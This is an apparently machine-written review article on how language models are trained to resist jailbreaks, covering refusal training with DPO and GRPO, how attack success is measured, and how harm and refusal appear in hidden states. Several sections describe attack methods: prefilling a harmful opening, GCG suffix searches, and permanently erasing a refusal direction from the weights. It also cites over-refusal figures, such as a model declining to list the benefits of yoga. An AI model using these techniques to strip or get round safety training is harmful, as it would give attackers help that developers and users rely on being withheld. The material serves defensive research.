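# Training language models to resist jailbreaks with signals from their hidden states and reasoning

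## Jailbreaks, refusal training and hidden states

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A chatbot will usually refuse the request "Write a phishing email", but the same person may get the email by presenting the request as part of a novel, encoding it, or adding a string of odd characters found by a search program. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreak techniques on eight models whose weights anyone can download, and found that the techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

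Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned to predict text. Most of this refusal training scores only the model's answer. A newer group of methods also scores or constrains the vectors the network computes, its confidence, or the reasoning it writes before answering.

### From a request to an answer

A language model cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two corrections to every token's vector. An attention block computes one of them from the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, which is how the vector for "email" comes to reflect that "phishing" stood before it. A feed-forward block computes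 the other from that position alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h_ℓ is the token's vector after layer ℓ. That vector is a hidden state, also called an activation or internal representation. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens computes 640 of them, each typically thousands of numbers long, before it has written a word.

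To choose the next token, the model rescales the last token's hidden state at the final layer and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After the phishing request, a chat model with good refusal training gives "Sorry" a high probability and "Subject" a low one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. An answer may take several hundred draws, and because they are random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and the email on another.

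Hidden states carry information well before it shows in the text. Lombardo and colleagues trained a linear map for each layer to predict the token that the last layer would rank highest. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the map's top prediction after the first layer was right at about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Applying the model's own output matrix to the same early states recovered almost nothing, so it took a trained map to extract the information. Probes work on the same principle. They are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states.

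Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, and the trace becomes part of the text they use to compute the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much the trace affects refusal. For each of 1,946 prompts, they sampled five traces from four open models, then five answers from each trace. Holding the trace fixed substantially reduced how much the answers varied between refusing and complying. In one model, the opening sentence of the trace could determine whether the model refused. Traces that began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to a compliance score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the opening was "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused in all 15 samples.

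### Training a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with the answers they want. For each token of a wanted answer, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. It then uses differentiation to find how each weight in the network affects the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After training on enough harmful requests paired with polite refusals, the model becomes likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry". The model learns from texts that somebody else chose and gets no feedback on the answers it would have written itself.

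Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. The rule might be a safety classifier or a second model trained on human judgements. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training is output-only if the reward or preference label depends only on the text produced.

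A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

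A_i is the advantage of answer i. Suppose four answers to the phishing request earn safety rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so the advantages are +0.97, +0.65, 0 and −1.62. Training strengthens the first two answers and weakens the last. It does neither to the answer with 0.6, though that answer would have been the best in a worse group. In the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage, so if the output includes a reasoning trace, a good final answer reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

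Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in the rewards. Four answers scoring 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 are practically equal, yet their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as in the first example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards prompts with little variation. It also notes a proposal to drop the division, though this weakens the signal from prompts where only a few answers succeed. When all the rewards are identical, the standard deviation is zero. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator, which makes the advantage zero in this case instead of undefined. A model therefore learns nothing from a prompt it already refuses every time for the same reward.

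GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways. The first, clipping, uses the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the answer was sampled. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. With a margin of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer from 0.10 improves the objective only up to 0.12. The second, the KL term, is a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. This discourages increasing reward by generating strange text. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04 in its runs and sampled 64 answers per question.

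### What training reads, and what it does with it

The formula for the advantage doesn't require the reward to come from the answer. A human or automatic judge can score the reasoning text instead. The training program can base the reward on the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens or to a verdict. It can also use the hidden states, either by applying a probe to them or by measuring how close they are to the states typical of safe reasoning. Reading hidden states, unlike reading the answer or the reasoning text, requires access to the network, which the developer has but an outside tester often lacks.

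How training uses the signal matters just as much. A latent reward is a number computed from hidden states, and GRPO treats it like any other reward. *DeepSeekMath* shows that supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and GRPO all make the same basic update, which multiplies the gradient of some tokens' log-probability by a weight. The reward only sets that weight, so training makes the model write certain token sequences more often and changes its hidden states only as a by-product.

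The alternative is to compute a loss directly on the hidden states. The training program then differentiates through the network's layers and adjusts the weights so that the hidden state shifts in the desired direction. This needs no sampled answers. It also gives much denser guidance, because a reward is one number for a whole answer, while the gradient of such a loss has an entry for every component of the hidden state. The risk is that training changes the hidden state without changing the model's behaviour.

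A judge's score for a finished text can normally serve only as a reward, because gradients can't pass through the discrete step of sampling a token. Hidden states and probabilities can serve either as a reward or as a loss that is differentiated directly. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a method that uses hidden states in both ways.

### How hard the attacker tries

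A defence that stops known jailbreaks may do nothing against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most published evaluations of defences don't account for this. Their account suggests three levels of attack strength.

- A static attack is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, written without access to the defended model. It is cheap and repeatable, and a defence may have trained on prompts much like it.
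- A generic optimised attack runs a standard search algorithm against the defended model without redesigning it for the defence. The usual example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to find a suffix of 20 or so tokens that makes the model comply. It takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix.
- An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for the specific defence, or trains on it, with a substantial budget. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop of proposing prompts, scoring them against the target, selecting the best and updating the search. A program can run the loop, and so can a person.

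Weak and strong attacks can give very different estimates of how well a defence works. Spotlighting, for example, marks trusted text with special delimiters to defend against prompt injection, a related problem in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time with a search adapted to the defence. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the worst attack could succeed.

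An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients and read hidden states. An attacker with black-box access sends prompts and sees the output text, sometimes with token probabilities. This difference matters for defences built on hidden states because only a white-box attacker can target those states directly.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The defence success rate is the remaining share, so an ASR of 12% means a defence success rate of 88%. Both rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as a harmful answer, which headline figures tend not to show.

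In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the success rate when a request counts as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also tested repeated attempts without a jailbreak. Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers when asked 50 plainly worded requests once each. When asked each request 100 times at an ordinary sampling temperature, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests according to an automatic judge, and to about 42% according to an informal reading of the answers.

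The choice of judge can matter even more. The crudest judge counts any answer without phrases such as "I'm sorry" as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, this kind of judge counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while one that checked for useful content counted 2.7%. They inspected 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

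The stricter judge followed the StrongREJECT criteria of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the request and the answer, marks whether the answer refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives any refusal a score of 0. For other answers, it rescales the specificity and convincingness ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so ratings of 4 and 3 give (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the same 0 to 1 scale, StrongREJECT overstated harmfulness by 0.01 on average, and phrase matching overstated it by 0.48. Some papers report the average score and others report the share of answers that score above a threshold such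 as 0.5, so figures of the two kinds are not interchangeable.

The requests mostly come from a few public collections. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) Built HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and the rest involving images. They found that the limit on response length can change the ASR measured by phrase matching by up to 30%, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, but Chao and colleagues took 27 of them from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on both sets are not quite independent evidence.

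A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured separately. In the MLCommons test, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that these models reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behaviour with a benign one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a plan for a fake charity with a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about them, so answering all 100 is not obviously the right target.

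## What training on outputs alone rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a training method that doesn't need to sample answers during training. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l. In safety training, y_w is usually a refusal and y_l a harmful answer to the same request.

### The DPO loss

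For any answer y, let

r(y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model. The loss on one example is

L = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer, with both changes measured from the reference model.

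Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. For a given reward, the best model under that penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. They assume that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The common term cancels in that difference, which leaves the DPO loss.

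With β = 0.1, r is 0 for both answers before training, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the refusal's log-probability by 2 and lowers the harmful answer's by 8, the difference in r becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The weight on further updates from this pair drops from 0.5 to 0.27, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

The loss would also be 0.31 if the two log-probabilities had changed by −5 and −15. In that case the refusal is about 150 times less likely than before training, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. This is called likelihood displacement. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) reports it in Gemma 2 trained with DPO. Across eight model families, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, but it increased over-refusal and made answers less useful. The paper's alternative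 loss, which penalises drift in each answer's probability separately, reduced both problems while still using only the probabilities of the two answers.

A wide gap between r(y_w) and r(y_l) does not guarantee safety either. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted preference pairs by how unequally the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about the two answers. Training on the more unequal half produced larger gaps but slightly less safe models, a result they interpret as overfitting.

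### Same probabilities, same loss

For each pair of answers, the loss depends only on the log-probabilities that the model being trained and a fixed reference model give them. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so any two models that give the same next-token probabilities throughout both answers have the same loss.

Two networks with the same output probabilities can still have different hidden states. Suppose we rotate the final hidden state h, after rescaling, with a matrix R and apply the opposite rotation to the output matrix W. The token scores are (W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h, so every probability is unchanged, though a probe trained on the old hidden states may fail on the new ones. Earlier layers can differ even more. One network might first represent a request as harmful in its tenth layer and another only in its thirtieth, and both could give "Sorry"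 a probability of 0.98. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the text also gives networks with equal output probabilities the same expected reward, because they produce the same texts equally often.

Training on outputs alone changes a model's hidden states only as a by-product. This matters because training covers a finite set of texts. Two models can agree on all of those texts and still respond differently to a new jailbreak, depending on their internal computations. If they gave the same probabilities to every possible text, they would be equally safe against anyone who can only send prompts, even if their hidden states differed.

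Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, measured how far safety training moves a model's hidden states. They ran 400 benign and jailbreak instructions through a model before and after training, and computed the Euclidean distance between the two hidden states of the last token at each layer. DPO moved the hidden states less than supervised training on refusals did, and it also improved safety less. Jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 40.05% of the time before training. When both methods updated all the weights and used only safety data, the success rate fell to 15.95% after DPO and 0.05% after supervised training. The model's mathematics score also fell, from 71.2 to 66.4 with DPO and to 60.4 with supervised training.

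How far hidden states move doesn't indicate whether the change is useful or damaging. Mou and colleagues also tried supervised training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Compared with updating all the weights, LoRA moved hidden states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks. The attack success rate was 7.80% and the mathematics score was 70.2, a much better trade-off. So it matters on which prompts the hidden states move, and training on outputs alone can affect this even though its loss has no term for hidden states.

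### Refusals a few tokens deep

Researchers often attribute two weaknesses of refusal training to objectives that score only the model's outputs and leave open how it produces them. One is that a refusal may depend almost entirely on its opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the answers of the base model, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue such an opening with a refusal, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its visible effect by making a few opening tokens likely.

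Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models along harmful answers. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. In an extreme case of this problem, training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero. The whole answer then has zero probability too, even if the model would write the rest with certainty once someone supplied that token.

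An attacker can write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful content 42.1% of the time when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. GCG partly works the same way, since its search usually looks for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely. Further training can also undo the opening refusal. After six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

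Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the sampling process, which rarely contain or produce answers that open harmfully. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would write after one. Their explanation doesn't involve hidden states.

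To fix this, they built examples in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer are followed immediately by a refusal. They then fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, some paired with these interrupted answers, together with ordinary benign instructions.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
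| GCG, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, same 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General usefulness barely changed, with the model's win rate against a fixed comparison model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair worked best on the attack it resembled, and GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO itself has a similar effect on later tokens when training proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, mean suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0 under staged training.

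There is also evidence that hidden states contain information about harm that shallow refusals don't use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text increasingly well as the answer grew longer. The model may therefore represent the harm clearly while it continues to write the answer.

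### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

The other weakness is superficial safety alignment, in which a safe final answer follows unsafe reasoning or hidden states. Luo et al. illustrate it with a request for an abusive letter about a colleague's marriage. The model refuses, but its reasoning trace repeats the abusive content, so a user who can see the trace still sees that content.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in safety in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They counted a reasoning trace as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and gave it as a reason to refuse or redirect, or if a safety classifier judged the whole trace safe. The classifier judged the answer separately. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which only the reasoning or only the answer was safe, for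 plain requests and for requests where the attacker had written the start of the reasoning. "DS" marks DeepSeek's reasoning models.

| Model | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, prefilled | SafeChain, plain | SafeChain, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.75 | 37.38 | 20.80 | 31.20 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 23.64 | 28.75 | 22.40 | 26.20 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 2.56 | 33.23 | 15.00 | 34.40 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 26.20 | 25.56 | 20.20 | 22.00 |
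| GPT-oss-20B | 0.00 | 1.60 | 5.80 | 10.80 |

These rates include safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, as well as superficial safety alignment. Safe reasoning with an unsafe answer must have been the more common mismatch in DS-Qwen2-14B on plain StrongREJECT requests, because 65.8% of traces contained a sentence that recognised the harm and turned away from it, but only 61.0% of answers were safe. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes the same reversal in hidden states, where refusal scores stayed high through the intermediate reasoning steps and dropped sharply just before the answer.

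Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rewarding only the final answer. In support, they report that hidden states separated harmful from benign prompts more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. This fits their explanation, but they measured finished models rather than comparing training runs that differed only in the reward. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) suggests another possible cause: safety training often uses simple refusals, which teach a model how to end its response but leave intact its habit of following instructions while reasoning.

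Models that reason more safely also tend to answer more safely, though, even if the reasoning and answer don't match in every individual output. *SafeRBench* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.95 across models between how well their traces recognised harmful intent and how risky their answers were. Better output-only training might therefore improve the reasoning as well.

### Training against an attacker

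DPO on a fixed dataset is a weak baseline for judging a method that uses hidden states. Output-only training can do much better if a second model keeps producing new attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together in a system called AdvGame.

Each round starts with a harmful or benign request. The attacker rewords it twice, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model then compares the answers in pairs. The defender's better answer is the one that steers more successfully towards safe, related information if the request is harmful, or the more helpful one if it is benign. The attacker does better when a harmful request gets help or a benign one gets deflected, but a rewording that changes the meaning of the request loses automatically. A DPO loss trains both models on these comparisons.

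With the swapped preferences, the attacker has to disguise harmful requests as harmless ones and vice versa. Reversing the defender's preferences would have been easier, but it would have let the attacker win by making the defender write gibberish. The half of the game with harmless requests also discourages the defender from refusing everything.

On a fixed set of adversarial HarmBench prompts, AdvGame cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B from 31.6% to 4.7%. An earlier method, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, reached 16.8%. AdvGame also raised Qwen's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 55.5 to 61.3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model complied with also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. For both models, search attacks run directly against the defender succeeded more often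 than the fixed HarmBench prompts.

Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the method in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of weights over time | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO in place of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |

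Training the attacker helped, but less than having the judge compare answers side by side or sampling those answers from a running average of each model's recent weights. A DPO baseline without these features can therefore be much weaker than output-only training that has them. The WildJailbreak figures may also overstate how well the method works, since its training requests came from the same collection.

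OpenAI has used the same general idea on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The training loop runs as follows.

1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal for the attack.
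2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the results and revises it before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering material that a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn a reward of 0.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on from there.
5. The program scores both models, and reinforcement learning updates them.

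Most of the tasks involve prompt injection. The attacker is rewarded if the planted goal is achieved, and the defender is rewarded if it ignores that goal and finishes the original task. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's output is to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or by helping in a safe way. A filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. All these rewards depend on what the defender writes or does, with no term for its hidden states.

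An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets. In a smaller controlled comparison, defenders became more robust against direct prompt injection when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed frozen.

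OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. This is probably the strongest published example of output-only adversarial training, but it provides much more evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that violate content policies, and their robustness results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection.

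### Where plain GRPO gets stuck

Many methods that add a latent reward build on GRPO, so plain GRPO is their natural baseline, but it has its own problems in safety training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. All eight outputs were unsafe in about half of the groups, so every advantage in those groups was zero, which the paper calls advantage collapse.

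If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G outputs contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 34%. With p = 0.01, it is 8%, so the model gets correction least often on the prompts where it most needs it. Sampling 64 outputs instead of 8 raises the 8% to 47% but takes eight times as much generation.

The other failure, unsafe diversification, appears when developers add an entropy bonus, a common extra term that rewards varied outputs. Once the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the KL penalty still affect the model. Chen and colleagues prove that if all the outputs within reach are unsafe and earn equal rewards, the optimum raises each one's reference probability to the power

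α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

and rescales. Here λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. With equal weights, two unsafe outputs with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 move to 0.67 and 0.33. The model becomes more varied in how it complies and no safer. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and the theorem predicts no such spreading.

The proposed repair, Beacon, has four parts. It pairs the outputs with the highest and lowest advantages and keeps the 75% of pairs with the widest gaps. For harmful prompts, it adds a supervised loss on a safe reference output, so the model has a safe example to learn from even when every sampled output is unsafe. For benign prompts, the reward also counts usefulness and honesty, so a needless refusal can't score well on safety alone. An extra KL penalty, applied only to benign prompts, keeps the model close to its original behaviour on them.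 Beacon's reward model scores the reasoning trace as well as the answer, but it doesn't use hidden states.

Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35.05% of HarmBench requests before training, 31.89% after DPO, 27.74% after plain GRPO, 23.24% after supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and 3.99% after Beacon. Three existing remedies for advantage collapse did no better on average than plain GRPO, which suggests that breaking ties between rewards isn't enough by itself. Adding the reference outputs to filtered GRPO cut the average error across four safety tests from 5.16% to 2.36%, but raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. The two measures for benign prompts then reduced over-refusal to 1.2%.

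Beacon improved on plain GRPO much less consistently with DeepSeek's distilled models. On HarmBench, where lower scores are better, Beacon scored 30.90% against GRPO's 31.89% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but 20.93% against 18.77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Its clearest gain on the larger model was in over-refusal, which was 0.4% with Beacon and 25.6% with GRPO.

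## How harm and refusal show up in hidden states

To train on hidden states, developers first need to turn each one, a vector of thousands of numbers, into a single score. They usually run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record a hidden state for each request, and find a direction along which the two groups differ. The score of a new hidden state is its position along that direction.

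### From two groups of requests to a score

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a recipe that many later papers follow. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that separate the user's instruction from the answer. At each of these tokens and each layer, they took the difference of means:

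r = mean hidden state for harmful instructions − mean hidden state for harmless instructions

Taking one vector for each combination of 32 layers and five formatting tokens gives 160 candidates. Each was tested on 32 further instructions of each kind, and one was chosen based on how well it could switch refusal on and off with little other change in behaviour.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Four harmful requests produce (6, 4), (6, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2), and four harmless ones produce (3, 0), (3, −2), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2).

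1. The class means are (4, 3) and (1, −1).
2. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).
3. The midpoint between the means, (2.5, 1), serves as the zero of the scale.
4. A new request at (3, 2) lies (0.5, 1) from the midpoint, so its score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1.

The class means score +2.5 and −2.5, so the new request is on the harmful side, but less clearly than a typical harmful request.

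A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but training picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples. In the example, the first number has a variance of 4 within each group and the second a variance of 1, so the second is more reliable. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit such a probe, here divides each component of the difference between the group means by its variance, which gives weights of 0.75 and 4. The request at (3, 2) now scores 4.375, which the function σ converts to a 99% probability of harm. The two methods disagree about a request at (6, −0.5). The difference of means gives +0.9, which is on the harmful side, while the probe gives −3.375, or a 3% probability of harm.

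The best token and layer vary between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. It also groups prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas Arditi and colleagues grouped them by whether they were harmful. If a model refuses every harmful request and no others, the two groupings are identical, so no one can tell from the data whether the resulting direction represents harm or refusal.

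### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues then tested what happens when the direction is missing. They erased it from every hidden state, at all layers and token positions, by subtracting the state's component along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the example, the state (3, 2) has a component of 3.4 along (0.6, 0.8), and erasing it leaves (0.96, −0.72).

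They did this to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models normally refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, but without the direction r they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker with the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the hidden states. On HarmBench, this edit gave an attack success rate of 79.2% for Qwen 7B, about the same as GCG's 79.5%, although GCG searches for a new suffix for each request. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it.

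### More than one direction

More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They optimised each direction so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it would make the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights.

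Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions whose strength stayed the same at every layer when they erased the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together broke refusal more often than erasing the difference of means. An attacker can also target such directions using only text. GCG suffixes optimised to suppress one of them succeeded 36% of the time.

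*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) cautions that finding a new refusal direction perpendicular to the old one is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, even two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The gain from erasing several directions together is better evidence that separate mechanisms exist.

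Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct but had much in common, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. Erasing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

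Changing a single direction in the hidden states therefore seems to be an effective way to control refusal, but that direction seems to capture only part of how the model represents it. A training method that preserves only that direction could leave an attacker other ways to suppress refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Researchers can separate a model's signals of harm and refusal by looking at requests it gets wrong, meaning harmful ones it answers and harmless ones it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, compared the hidden states for these requests with those for ordinary ones at two tokens. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the last formatting token, by whether the model refused it. In Llama 2, the harm direction from the earlier token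 and the refusal direction from the later one had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

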